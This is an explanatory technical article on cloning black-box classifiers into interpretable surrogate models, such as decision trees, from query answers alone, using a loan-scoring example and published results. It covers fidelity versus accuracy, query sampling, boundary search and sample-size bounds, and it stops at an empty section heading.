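# Behavioral cloning of black-box models: building an interpretable surrogate without the training data

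## What it means to clone a model from its answers

Behavioral cloning trains a model to imitate a decision-maker, using a record of what the decision-maker did in many situations. The decision-maker can be a person, such as a pilot, or another machine-learning model. An outsider can use cloning to study a model that only its owner can inspect, by asking it many questions and training a second model, simple enough to read, on the answers.

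Suppose a lender scores loan applications with such a model. An outsider can submit an application with any income, debt and payment history, and the model returns either "repay" or "default". The outsider makes up several thousand applications, records the answer to each, and trains a decision tree on the results. A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions in which each route ends at a leaf, which holds an answer. The finished tree has three questions. The first is whether debt payments take more than 40 percent of the applicant's income. If they do, the tree predicts "repay" if the applicant has held the same job for two years and "default" otherwise. If they don't, it predicts "default" if the applicant missed a payment in the past year and "repay" otherwise.

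The lender's model is the *original*, the tree is the *clone*, and each made-up application is a *query*. Training the clone is ordinary supervised learning, which means fitting a model to examples that come with an answer attached. Write $f_O$ for the original, $f_C$ for the clone and $z_1, \dots, z_N$ for the queries. Training looks for the clone that makes this average as small as possible:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_C(z_j),\, f_O(z_j)\big)$$

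Here $\ell$ is a penalty for disagreement, in the simplest case 0 when the two outputs match and 1 when they differ. The formula does not include whether any applicant repaid a loan. Unceta, Nin and Pujol (2019), in *Copying Machine Learning Classifiers*, call the average penalty the empirical fidelity error. *POETREE* (2022), a paper on learning readable decision rules from demonstrations, uses essentially the same expression for behavioral cloning of an expert, replacing the queries with the situations the expert met and the original's outputs with the expert's actions.

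A clone has many names. *SAFE ML* (Gosiewska, Lubon and colleagues, 2019) lists surrogate, proxy model, shadow model, metamodel and emulator. However, it uses "surrogate" for nearly the reverse, a complex model that helps to train a simple one. Unceta and colleagues prefer "copy". "Student" comes from distillation, which trains a small model on a large one's outputs, usually so that the small model performs the task well. A copy has the narrower purpose of reproducing the original's decisions, including the bad ones.

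### Faithful to the original, wrong about the world

*Fidelity* is how often the clone's output matches the original's, while *accuracy* is how often a model's output matches the true answer. The two can differ widely, as an example with ten invented applicants shows.

| Applicant | Debt over 40%? | Same job two years? | Missed a payment? | Clone | Original | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
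| 1 | no | yes | no | repay | repay | repaid |
| 2 | no | no | no | repay | repay | defaulted |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | default | default | repaid |
| 4 | no | no | yes | default | default | defaulted |
| 5 | yes | yes | no | repay | repay | defaulted |
| 6 | yes | yes | yes | repay | repay | repaid |
| 7 | yes | no | no | default | default | repaid |
| 8 | yes | no | yes | default | default | defaulted |
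| 9 | no | yes | no | repay | repay | repaid |
| 10 | yes | no | no | default | repay | repaid |

The clone makes the same prediction as the original for nine of the ten applicants, so its fidelity on this set is 90 percent. It predicts the actual outcome for five, so its accuracy is 50 percent, compared with 60 percent for the original. Both models predicted that applicants 3 and 7 would default, but they repaid their loans. Somebody examining the lender wants to find these errors, so a clone that corrected them would be worse because it would hide how the original behaves.

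Applicants 7 and 10 give the same answers to all three questions, but the original model gives them different outputs. Unless its outputs vary at random, the original must use information that the tree leaves out. No tree restricted to these three questions could match the original on both applicants.

Fidelity also depends on the inputs used to measure it, so the choice of queries matters a great deal. If most real applicants resembled number 10, the same tree would score far below 90 percent. Fidelity can be misleadingly high when the original model gives the same answer for most inputs. If a lender's model outputs "repay" for 95 percent of applicants, a clone that outputs "repay" for everybody has a fidelity of 95 percent but contains no information about who gets refused.

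Published results often give only the copy's accuracy, which is a poor substitute for how often it agrees with the original model. In *Towards Global Explanations for Credit Risk Scoring*, Unceta, Nin and Pujol (2018) used records from the bank BBVA on 1,328 mortgage applicants in Mexico, of whom 1,025 paid off their loans. Their original model was a gradient-boosted tree, which adds up the outputs of many small trees. It classified 79 percent of the held-out test applicants correctly. They generated a million random queries, recorded the original's answers and trained a single decision tree on them. Over 100 runs, the single tree's accuracy on the same test applicants averaged 73.9 percent.

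Given their accuracies, the two models could have agreed on anywhere from about 53 to 95 percent of those applicants. Agreement was at the top of that range if the clone repeated every one of the original's errors and added some of its own, and at the bottom if their errors never coincided. The clone could therefore have been a good copy of the original, even though its predictions were less accurate than a rule predicting repayment for everyone, which would have been right about 77 percent of the time.

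### The first clones imitated pilots

Behavioral cloning was first used to copy people's skills, and its inventors wanted the result to be readable. *Acquiring Control Knowledge from Examples*, a paper on learning control rules, traces the term to 1990 work by Donald Michie and two colleagues, who cloned people balancing a pole. In the best-known early experiment, described in *Learning to Fly* (1992), Sammut, Hurst and colleagues modified a flight simulator to log a person's actions at the controls. They ran a tree-learning program on the log and used the resulting tree as an autopilot.

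*A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes a set-up in which three people each flew the same flight plan 30 times, producing about 90,000 recorded events. The researchers split the plan into seven stages, from take-off to landing, and trained four trees for each stage, one each for the elevator, rollers, thrust and flaps. They trained a separate set of trees for each pilot, because people fly the same route in different ways. Some of the rules were very short. One take-off rule amounts to pulling back hard on the stick once the aircraft is moving, until the nose has risen past a set angle.

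To get the most readable rule, the researchers pruned the trees a little at a time until the aircraft no longer flew correctly, then kept the smallest version that still worked. Pruning also removed the pilots' slips and hesitations. *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data* (Michie and Camacho, 1994) reports this "clean-up" effect in a simulated F-16 fighter, where an autopilot assembled from 72 learned behaviors controlled the aircraft more tightly than the person it imitated. This helps if the goal is a good autopilot, but it makes the copy less faithful, and an auditor looking for a lender's slips would not want them pruned away.

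Researchers hoped to understand the clones by reading them, but this hope was only partly met. According to *Improving the Robustness and Encoding Complexity of Behavioural Clones*, the aim was to build robust controllers that people could understand, and Bratko (1997) wanted to learn "what exactly a human operator is doing and why". But Bain and Sammut concede that the rule sets were very often large and hard to follow, and that clones could fail entirely in situations outside their training data. Before printing the rules for a left turn, they pruned them much more than usual to make them understandable.

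A pilot reacts to something seen a second or more earlier, and the log doesn't show what it was, so the researchers had to guess the delay and pair each action with an earlier state of the aircraft. An outsider cloning a model avoids this difficulty because they know exactly which input produced each output. They can also choose the next input freely.

Craven and Shavlik (1994), in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, took advantage of this. Earlier methods searched a network for rules that described its behavior. Craven and Shavlik treated the network as a teacher that could answer queries, and trained rules on its answers. Their next method, TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, present, produces a decision tree. They tried it on four tasks and reported fidelity as well as accuracy, both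 on held-out test cases:

| Task | Network's accuracy | Clone's accuracy | Clone's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

On the promoter task, which is to recognize stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene starts, the clone gave the correct answer more often than it agreed with the network. On heart disease it was right far more often than a conventional tree trained directly on the patients' records, which was right 71 percent of the time. So a clone can be a useful predictor in its own right. However, TREPAN started from the network's training examples and also used them to generate realistic queries. The later theory of copying by Unceta and colleagues assumes instead that the training data are lost, that the model's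 internals are secret and that each query returns only a class label.

### What an outsider can get

Outsiders differ a good deal in what they can obtain, and each kind of access changes what a clone-builder can do.

| Access | In the lender's case | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | "default" | Which side of the decision boundary a query falls on |
| Soft outputs | "default, probability 0.54" | How close the query is to the boundary |
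| Training inputs | Past applications | Where realistic inputs lie |
| Weights | The numbers inside the model | A way to examine the computation directly |

These levels of access are usually called black-box, grey-box and white-box, but writers define the terms differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses "grey-box" for access to limited internals, such as the log-probabilities that a model assigns to its outputs. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating incidents, uses it for access to usage logs, system prompts and records of an agent's actions. The forensics paper also includes training data in white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues treat it as "model information", separate from access to the model. Treating it separately fits current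 practice better, since a company can publish a model's weights and withhold the training data.

Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues (2024), in *Towards algorithm auditing*, use a finer scale of seven levels. They place surrogate explanations at level 3, where an auditor can supply inputs and observe outputs. Auditors get true outcomes only at level 4, so at level 3 they can measure a clone's fidelity to the original but not the accuracy of either model.

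Cloning needs at least hard labels from the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access should be the minimum for any informative audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system. Soft outputs give more information per query, but they may also reveal more than the owner would like. Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders can use log-probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its architecture.

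A model's training data are usually harder to get than its answers. The owner may not be allowed to share private data, such as bank or medical records, or may want to protect trade secrets. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes AI companies growing more restrictive about their data and designs as competition increases. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists many things that companies might open to auditors, including summaries of the training data but not the data themselves. The data may also have been lost. Unceta and colleagues consider firms that still run a model but cannot retrain it because they no longer have the records behind it.

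### One applicant or all of them

The three-question tree is a *global* clone, meant to match the original model across the whole range of possible applications. A *local* clone only has to match it on applications similar to a given one. To build one for a refused applicant, we generate many slightly altered versions of the application, run them through the original model, and fit a simple model to those answers alone. LIME, which *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2020) gives as an example of a local surrogate, works roughly this way.

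Local clones of the same model can differ greatly. If the lender's model behaves like the tree, a local clone for an applicant with heavy debt and 23 months in the same job will show that one more month of employment changes the answer and a missed payment doesn't. For an applicant with little debt, the local clone will show the opposite. Each clone is accurate near its own applicant but would be misleading if applied to the other.

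Whether a local or a global clone is better depends on who needs the explanation. Banks must legally be able to explain why they refused someone credit (Burkart and Huber, 2020, *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*). A local clone addresses that one refusal, but a regulator who wants to know whether the lender penalizes everyone who has recently changed jobs needs a global clone. In the mortgage study, Unceta and colleagues argue that local explanations fail regulatory requirements because they rest on attributes that people cannot interpret. That seems to be an objection to the attributes, though, and a global clone built on the same attributes would fail for the same reason.

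### When a tree stops being readable

Molnar and colleagues count linear models, decision trees and decision rules as interpretable because a person can give each part a meaning. A weight in a linear model is the effect of one feature, and a branch in a tree is a condition that anyone can check. They add that a very deep tree or a linear model with hundreds of features is no longer very interpretable.

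Decision trees become harder to interpret as they get deeper. Burkart and Huber give decision trees of depth 3 as an example of an interpretable class of models. Such a tree has at most three questions on any path and at most eight leaves. Each extra level can double the number of leaves, so a tree of depth 12 can have 4,096. A reader could still follow one applicant through twelve questions, but to learn which debt-free applicants the model rejects, they would have to search thousands of leaves and combine the results.

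Craven and Shavlik therefore capped their trees at 15 questions. Comprehensibility is hard to measure, so they counted questions and the conditions inside them. On the protein-coding task, the conventional tree had 155 questions and TREPAN's averaged 10. TREPAN's questions are more complicated, though (of the form "do at least two of these three conditions hold?"), and contain 36 conditions in all. Capping the number of questions limits the clone's *capacity*, meaning how complicated a function it can represent. The mortgage study set no cap, so that its tree could follow the original's million answers as closely as possible. That helps fidelity, but the tree may grow too large to read.

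A small model can also be opaque if its inputs are. In a second experiment on the mortgage data, Unceta and colleagues built a credit model the way analysts commonly do. They combined the raw attributes into four new variables, then fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. Logistic regression is a transparent type of model, but its weights mean little when nobody can describe the variables they apply to. So the researchers cloned the entire pipeline, including the step that creates the variables, into a decision tree that uses the raw attributes. Accuracy fell from 77 percent to 71 percent.

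## How a clone is built from queries alone

An outsider who wants to clone the lender's model, and has none of its past applications, works through six steps:

1. Fix the range of each input, for example income from 0 to 300,000 dollars and time in the current job from 0 to 40 years.
2. Choose a query distribution, which is the rule for drawing made-up applications from within those ranges.
3. Send each query to the original and record the output.
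4. Fit a transparent model, such as a decision tree, to the recorded pairs.
5. Set the clone's capacity, for example by limiting the depth of the tree.
6. Draw fresh queries and measure how often the clone and the original agree on them.

Steps 3 and 4 are routine. The other four involve choices that the training data would normally settle.

Unceta and colleagues assume that the clone-builder knows the approximate range of each variable, because the queries would otherwise be of little use. If nearly all applicants earn less than 150,000 dollars and the builder lets income run to 3 million, 95 percent of evenly spread queries describe applicants with unrealistically high incomes. The same mistake on three inputs leaves about one realistic query in 8,000. The builder might find sensible ranges on an application form. In their experiments, though, Unceta and colleagues rescaled each variable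 using its mean and spread in the real dataset, so their queries fell in roughly the right range from the start.

The simplest query distribution is uniform, which gives every combination of values the same chance. A normal distribution puts more queries near the middle of each range. Unceta and colleagues recommend it when there are many inputs, because most of a large input space contains no real data. With either distribution, drawing each input separately ignores how the inputs are related, so some queries will describe impossible cases, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job.

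Even queries that perfectly imitate real applicants may not reveal where the original model's decision boundary lies. Suppose that people who repay and people who default form two well-separated clusters. The boundary runs somewhere between them, where applicants are rare, so few realistic queries fall near it. The clone could put its boundary anywhere between the clusters and still predict typical decisions correctly, but it would be a poor guide to how the lender treats unusual cases.

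The final test has the same limitation. Fresh queries show whether the clone has merely memorized the first batch, but not how well it does on real applicants, because they come from the same distribution as that batch. Unceta and colleagues, who had real data, found that their clone of the analysts' credit-scoring pipeline disagreed with the pipeline on 3.5 percent of invented mortgage applicants and 15 percent of real ones.

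Cloning worked much less well in a second case, where a simpler network imitated a neural network trained on loans from the website Lending Club. The two networks disagreed on about 4 percent of invented loans but 45 percent of real ones. Both classified 63 percent of the real loans correctly, so comparing their accuracy would not have revealed this disagreement.

The two figures sometimes match. The published accuracies for the gradient-boosted mortgage model didn't show how often the clone agreed with it, but Unceta and colleagues later measured 9 percent disagreement on both invented and real applicants. An outsider can measure only the disagreement on invented applicants, so they can't tell whether the figure for real applicants is similar.

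### The fidelity error and the joint optimization

Unceta and colleagues turned this procedure into a theory. Write $P_Z$ for the query distribution. The *fidelity error* of a clone is its expected disagreement with the original on a query from that distribution:

$$R(f_C) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P_Z}\big[\ell\big(f_C(z),\, f_O(z)\big)\big]$$

If the penalty is 1 when the two models differ and 0 when they agree, the fidelity error is the probability that they differ on a random query. A fidelity error of 0.03 means a fidelity of 97 percent. Training minimizes the average penalty over $N$ queries, which is an estimate of the fidelity error.

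Because the definition includes $P_Z$, a clone's fidelity error depends on the query distribution. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends this idea to explanations in general. It treats an explanation as a simpler model that must answer a chosen set of questions about a system, and defines the explanation's fidelity relative to how often each question comes up.

In ordinary learning, the data already exist and only the model is left to choose. A clone-builder chooses the data too. Unceta and colleagues therefore write copying as a joint optimization over the clone's parameters $\theta$ and the set of queries $Z$:

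$$\min_{\theta,\, Z}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_C(z_j;\theta),\, f_O(z_j)\big) + \Omega(\theta)$$

The term $\Omega(\theta)$ penalizes capacity. The formula comes from finding the parameters that are most probable given the original model's outputs, assuming that this probability falls off exponentially with disagreement and with distance from a prior guess.

Read literally, the formula has a flaw, because the easiest way to make the average disagreement small is to pick queries that the clone already gets right, such as a thousand applicants with no income. A more sensible aim is to find queries whose average disagreement closely approximates the full fidelity error, as Unceta, Palacios and colleagues (2019) framed the problem in *Sampling Unknown Decision Functions to Build Classifier Copies*. In *A Scalable and Efficient Iterative Method for Copying Machine Learning Classifiers*,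 Statuto, Unceta and colleagues (2022) reversed the literal approach by looking for queries on which the current clone does worst, then refitting the clone to do well on them.

Optimizing both at once is hard, partly because the clone has to be a type of model that can take in new queries as they arrive. The usual simplification is the *single-pass copy*, described in the six steps above, in which the builder draws all the queries first, labels them, and fits the clone once.

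### Why copying isn't ordinary learning

A bank's records are noisy. Two people can submit identical applications and have different outcomes because one later falls ill. A model that fits every record exactly also fits these accidents, so people who train models usually accept some training error and use held-out data to decide how much.

Unceta and colleagues argue that copying avoids this problem. An original that doesn't behave randomly always returns the same output for the same query, so its labels contain no noise. A clone with enough capacity can therefore match them all, which brings training error to zero. The only error left comes from the gaps between queries, and it approaches zero as the builder adds more queries, which they can generate without limit.

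This has a practical consequence. Someone building a clone can set its capacity during training, without held-out data. They first train the most flexible clone, $f_C^{\dagger}$, and note its error on the queries, $R_{emp}(f_C^{\dagger})$. Then they look for the simplest clone whose error is within a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ of that:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \Omega(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \big|R_{emp}(f_C) - R_{emp}(f_C^{\dagger})\big| < \varepsilon$$

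Unceta and colleagues cloned a neural network with a support vector machine, a classifier in which one setting controls how sharply the boundary can bend. They lowered the setting until the error changed by more than 0.0001. This clone matched the network better on new queries than the most flexible clone did.

Even a million queries fall far short of the limit, though. Spread evenly over 10 inputs, they form a grid with about four values per input, since $4^{10}$ is just over a million. Over 20 inputs, the grid has only about two values per input. A tree could have a separate leaf for each query, and so no training error, but still be untested at almost every point between the queries.

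The argument also holds only if the clone has enough capacity, which a readable tree usually lacks. Suppose the lender uses two scores, for debt and income, each from 0 to 1, and refuses anyone whose debt score is higher than their income score. The boundary is a diagonal line. Each question in an ordinary tree compares one input with a threshold, so the tree can only approximate the diagonal with a staircase of horizontal and vertical lines.

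A tree of depth 3 has eight leaves, enough to approximate the diagonal with four steps. The triangles between the steps and the diagonal cover one sixteenth of the square, so even the best such tree disagrees with the original on about 6 percent of uniform queries. Training on a billion queries instead of a thousand wouldn't lower this minimum. Each extra level halves it, to about 0.01 percent at depth 12, but a tree that deep is no longer readable.

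Limited capacity also makes the query distribution more important. If a clone can match the original everywhere, the choice of queries mostly affects how many it needs. A small tree can't match the original everywhere, so the choice of queries also determines where it makes errors. With uniform queries, it may use several of its eight leaves on combinations of features that no real applicant has. An auditor who needs a readable tree also has to reverse the capacity procedure by fixing the tree's size first and then reporting how often it still disagrees with the original.

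### When one answer fills a tiny part of the space

Suppose a model has 10 inputs and outputs "repay" only if every input is in the upper half of its range. This region fills $0.5^{10}$ of the space, or about 0.1 percent. Of a million uniform queries, about 977 will land in it. With 23 inputs, the expected number is about 0.1, so nine times out of ten no query would return "repay". The clone would then be a tree with one leaf, "default", and its measured fidelity on a million fresh uniform queries would probably be 100 percent.

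Unceta and colleagues call this *volume imbalance*, which is separate from how common each answer is in practice. If good applicants tend to score well on everything, most of the lender's actual customers could be inside the tiny region. In one of their illustrations, the two classes had equal numbers of training examples, yet random queries found only a few points of one class.

They also give a formula for how the sampling error of the estimated disagreement scales under uniform queries:

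$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N p_+}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{N p_-}}$$

Here $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the shares of the volume that belong to each answer. In the 10-input example, the first term is about 32 times as large as the second. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the small region, and halving that uncertainty takes four times as many queries.

The simplest remedy is class-balanced sampling, in which the builder keeps drawing until each answer has the same number of queries. To collect 500,000 "repay" queries in the 10-input example, the builder would need about 512 million uniform draws and would discard nearly all of them. Unceta and colleagues treat extra queries as a negligible burden, but they also suggest steering the generator towards places where the rarer answer has turned up. They balanced the classes in their experiment on 60 datasets.

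Balanced sampling only requires the builder to know the input ranges, but it has no effect until a query returns the rare answer. It also changes the query distribution by putting half the weight on 0.1 percent of the space, so fidelity measured on a balanced set isn't comparable with fidelity measured on a uniform set.

### Searching for the boundary

In the sampling paper, Unceta and colleagues describe a method that concentrates queries where the model's answer changes. It draws points uniformly at random until two in a row get different answers. The answer must change somewhere on the straight line between those two points, so the method queries the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends get different answers, and repeats. If the two points start 1 unit apart, about seven halvings bring them within 0.01 of each other.

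From there, the method picks a random direction and takes steps of 0.05 until the model's answer changes, then looks for a way back across the boundary. This leaves a zigzag thread of queries on both sides. Each thread has a maximum length and can branch into others. After a set number of threads, the method returns to random draws to find another part of the boundary. Half of the final queries come from this search, and half are ordinary random draws.

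Boundary search assumes numeric inputs, since there is no midpoint between "renter" and "homeowner". It also can't start until random draws have produced both answers. In the 23-input example, finding the first "repay" would take more than 8 million queries on average, though the search itself would then take few.

Unceta and colleagues compared this method with three others on six datasets. The originals were small neural networks, and the clones were decision trees, logistic regressions and two sizes of neural network. One of the other methods, a Bayesian one, treats the original as an unknown random function and sends queries where its estimate of that function is least certain. It learned the most from small numbers of queries but was by far the slowest.

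Boundary search worked well for logistic regression, which only needs to place a straight boundary. For decision trees, random sampling did best. The researchers attribute this to a tree needing queries in each region of the space before it can create a leaf there. Across the 24 combinations of dataset and clone, random sampling beat boundary search 8 times, tied 13 times and lost 3 times. But the test may have favored random sampling, because the reference points for measuring agreement were also drawn uniformly, balanced by class.

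### Copying in rounds

Statuto and colleagues keep the random draws but change what the clone trains on. In each round they send 100 new queries and add them to a stored set. For every stored query, they compare the clone's class probabilities with the original's hard label. They drop queries where the difference is below a threshold, since the clone has already learned those, and refit the clone on the rest.

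Dropping queries causes a new problem, which is that the clone forgets what it learned from them. Statuto and colleagues therefore add a penalty for moving away from the previous round's parameters:

$$\mathcal{L}_t = R_{emp}(\theta_t) + \lambda\,\lVert \theta_t - \theta_{t-1} \rVert$$

A large $\lambda$ preserves what the clone has already learned but makes it harder for the clone to adapt. If the stored set grows or stays the same size, which suggests that the clone is performing poorly on new queries, the method halves $\lambda$. If the set shrinks, the method multiplies $\lambda$ by 1.5.

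The researchers ran 30 rounds on each of 58 datasets. At the best setting, the iterative clone matched the accuracy of a single-pass clone on 53 datasets, did worse on four and did better on one, using about 14 percent as many training points on average. This saves memory but not queries, because each round still sends 100 new queries to the original model, so both methods use about 3,000 in total. The researchers picked the best threshold for each dataset using accuracy on real test data, which an outsider can't do.

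The queries came from a standard normal distribution, which assumes that the builder can put every input on a common scale. The clones were neural networks, and it isn't obvious how to apply the method to a decision tree. A network's parameters can change slightly between rounds, but refitting a tree may change its first split and therefore everything below it.

### Replacing labels with distances

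A hard label doesn't show how close a decision was. If the lender refuses everyone whose debt payments exceed 40 percent of income, applicants at 41 percent and 80 percent both get "default". An outsider can recover some of this information by asking how much an application would have to change to get a different answer.

Jiménez and Pujol (2026), in *Smoothing the Black-Box*, build clones from this information. They code the original's two answers as $+1$ and $-1$, and write $\xi(s)$ for the distance from query $s$ to the nearest point with the opposite answer. The clone then learns to predict a number instead of a label:

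$$\ell_\alpha(s) = f_O(s)\,\xi(s)^{\alpha}$$

The sign of the new target gives the answer, and its size depends on the distance from the boundary. With $\alpha = 0$ the target is the ordinary hard label, and with $\alpha = 1$ it is the full signed distance. Two queries on opposite sides of the boundary have hard labels of $-1$ and $+1$, however close together they are. Jiménez and Pujol prove that for $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 the targets of two queries $x$ and $y$ can differ by at most $2\,d(x,y)^{\alpha}$, where $d$ is the distance between them. Nearby queries therefore have similar targets, which are easier for a smooth model to learn.

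The original doesn't reveal the distances, so the builder has to estimate them with more queries. One algorithm surrounds each query with a cloud of test points, moves to the closest one with the opposite answer, and repeats the search from there with a smaller cloud. The other labels a small inner cloud and a larger outer cloud around each cluster center, then measures the distance from every inner point to the closest outer point with a different answer.

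The second algorithm needs far fewer calls to the original because neighboring queries share the same outer cloud. To get distances for 1,000 queries, the first algorithm needs 501,000 calls with 100 test points and five rounds. The second needs 11,000 with 100 clusters, each with 10 inner and 100 outer points.

Jiménez and Pujol tested the method on three artificial datasets with two inputs each and three real ones with 7, 30 and 60 inputs. The models they cloned were random forests, gradient-boosted trees and neural networks. For the main comparison, they trained every clone on a million points and measured how its errors changed when they used distances instead of hard labels. A negative number in the table means fewer errors. "Best $\alpha$" is the best of the several settings above zero that they tried.

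| Clone | Disagreement with original, $\alpha = 1$ | Disagreement, best $\alpha$ | Errors on the real task, $\alpha = 1$ | Task errors, best $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | +3.8% | −4.2% | −7.5% | −12.4% |
| Medium neural network | +7.7% | −1.6% | −7.0% | −15.1% |
| Large neural network | +6.0% | −4.1% | −16.6% | −19.9% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | +59.8% | +14.2% | +0.9% | −5.2% |

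These are relative changes, so a drop of 4 percent would take disagreement from 10 percent of queries to 9.6 percent. Full distances made every type of clone less faithful at this number of queries, although they often helped when there were fewer queries. Tuning $\alpha$ gave the neural networks a small gain in fidelity instead. The gain in accuracy was larger, because smooth targets even out irregularities in the original's boundary, some of which were mistakes. That accuracy gain is useful to a company that wants to replace an old model with a better one, but not to an auditor.

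Tree-based clones gained least. Even at the best $\alpha$, gradient-boosted trees disagreed with the original 14 percent more often than when trained on hard labels. Jiménez and Pujol think this is probably because such trees fit smooth functions poorly. They didn't test single decision trees, but a small tree outputs one constant value per leaf, so it would probably have at least as much trouble.

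The method also needs a meaningful distance between data points. Someone has to decide how many dollars of income count as much as a year of employment, and that choice changes the distances. The estimates also get worse with more input features. With the second algorithm, the average error in the clones' predicted distances was at most 0.04 on the datasets with two features and 0.44 on the one with 60.

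### Asking new questions at every branch

The remedies so far choose queries with little regard for the shape of the clone. TREPAN, Craven and Shavlik's tree-building method, chooses them as the tree grows. In an ordinary tree, deeper branches have less data to learn from. If 1,000 records are split evenly at every question, only about 63 reach each branch after four questions. A builder with access to the original model can query it for more labeled examples at each branch.

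TREPAN begins with a single leaf and repeatedly expands the one where a new question could do most for fidelity. It scores each leaf $n$ as

$$\text{reach}(n) \times \big(1 - \text{fidelity}(n)\big)$$

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the leaf. A leaf that receives 40 percent of inputs and matches the original on 90 percent of them scores 0.04. That puts it ahead of a leaf that receives 5 percent of inputs and matches on only half, which scores 0.025.

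To expand a leaf, TREPAN makes up new inputs that satisfy every condition on the path to it. In the lender's tree, these might be applicants with heavy debt and less than two years in the same job. TREPAN adds queries until it has at least 1,000 examples, chooses the single question that best separates the original model's answers, and then tries adding conditions to it. It stops dividing a leaf when the examples show with 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of the inputs there get the same answer, or when the tree reaches its maximum size.

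To make these inputs realistic, TREPAN uses the original model's training data to estimate how often each value of each feature occurs. The 86 to 96 percent fidelity that Craven and Shavlik reported therefore doesn't measure how well the method works for someone without that data.

Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, considers uniform queries reasonable if the aim is equal fidelity over the whole input space. A small tree often can't achieve that, so TREPAN concentrates its queries where real inputs are likely. When Craven replaced these with uniform queries, fidelity on real test cases was considerably worse in three of six tasks and about the same in the others. The uniform-query version still had the training examples, so an outsider with no data could do worse.

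Queries meant to be realistic can also reduce fidelity. TREPAN models each input separately and captures only some of the relationships between inputs. On a telephone dataset with many interdependent inputs, it generated misleading combinations, and fidelity was considerably higher when Craven used only the training examples.

*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) uses a richer model of the inputs, a mixture of Gaussians, which describes the data as overlapping clusters, each with its own center and spread. The method then grows a decision tree one split at a time, drawing new inputs for each leaf and labeling them with the original model. Each new split is the one that most reduces the variety of labels within a leaf.

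An older method, born-again trees, draws inputs from the whole distribution and discards the ones that don't reach the right leaf. If each split halves the inputs, this discards 31 of every 32 draws at a depth of five. Bastani and colleagues avoid this by cutting off the bell curves at the leaf's thresholds and drawing directly from what remains.

They compared the result with CART, a standard tree-learning algorithm that doesn't generate new inputs. The classification results below are F1 scores, which combine the share of the original's positive cases that the clone finds with the share of the clone's positives that the original also labels positive. A perfect score is 1. All the scores measure agreement with the original on held-out real data.

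| Dataset | Original | Bastani and colleagues | CART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Random forest | 0.957 | 0.945 |
| Breast cancer | Neural network | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Dermatology | Random forest | 0.970 | 0.967 |
| Dermatology | Neural network | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer | Random forest | 0.900 | 0.818 |
| Prostate cancer | Neural network | 0.842 | 0.820 |

The method also did better on the six other problems in the comparison, which involved predicting numbers or imitating controllers. Most of the gains were small. The largest was on the prostate cancer dataset, which has only 97 patients. This fits the idea that extra queries help most when there is little data.

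Bastani and colleagues also prove that their procedure converges to $T^*$, the tree it would build with unlimited queries at every leaf. For any small $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, enough queries will produce a tree that agrees with $T^*$ on at least a share $1-\epsilon$ of inputs, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof assumes, among other things, that there is always a single best question. It does not show that $T^*$ is a faithful clone. If the lender's boundary is diagonal and the tree has eight leaves, $T^*$ itself is wrong on at least 6 percent of uniform inputs.

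The extracted tree also stabilizes slowly as the number of samples grows. The researchers built ten trees from the same model of diabetes risk and compared them node by node. On average, two trees had the same question at 52 percent of matching positions with 2,000 samples per question, and at 67 percent with 20,000. Born-again trees reached only 25 percent. Even with 20,000 samples, though, a third of the questions depended on which random inputs the method drew. Someone who reads only one extracted tree could easily mistake one of these questions for a fact about the original model.

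Like TREPAN, this method fits its sampling distribution to the training data, so neither works from queries alone in its published form, but both could use another source of realistic inputs. *AID* (Hoang, Hong and colleagues, 2021) describes a hospital that wants to clone a disease-prediction service owned by another company. The hospital can't see the service's training data but has records of its own patients. It wants to send as few of these records as possible, because each query costs money and may expose private information.

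The method uses the answers so far to train a second model that predicts which patients the clone and the service will disagree about, then picks the next queries from those patients. It requires soft outputs because it measures disagreement as the difference between probabilities. The resulting clone is built for one hospital's patients and may be much less faithful for patients elsewhere.

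## What theory says a finite set of answers can establish

An outsider can measure how often a clone matches the lender's model on invented applications as precisely as they like. They draw $n$ fresh queries independently from the query distribution and record the share on which the two models agree. Write $\hat F$ for this share and $F$ for the true fidelity, which is the share they would get from unlimited queries. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent yes-or-no results can stray from its expected value:

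$$P\big(|\hat F - F| \ge t\big) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

To be 95 percent confident that the estimate is within $t$ of the truth, the outsider sets the right-hand side to 0.05 and solves for $n$. For a margin of one percentage point, this gives

$$n = \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2t^2} = \frac{\ln 40}{2 \times 0.01^2} \approx 18{,}400$$

For a margin of one point, 18,400 queries are enough. A margin of half a point takes four times as many, about 74,000. These numbers don't depend on the original model, so they are the same whether it has three inputs or three thousand.

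The queries have to be fresh and independent. Boundary search can't supply them, because it picks each query using the answers to earlier ones. An outsider who tests 100 clones on the same queries and keeps the best needs about 41,500 queries, because testing more clones raises the chance that one scores well by luck.

### When real applicants differ from the queries

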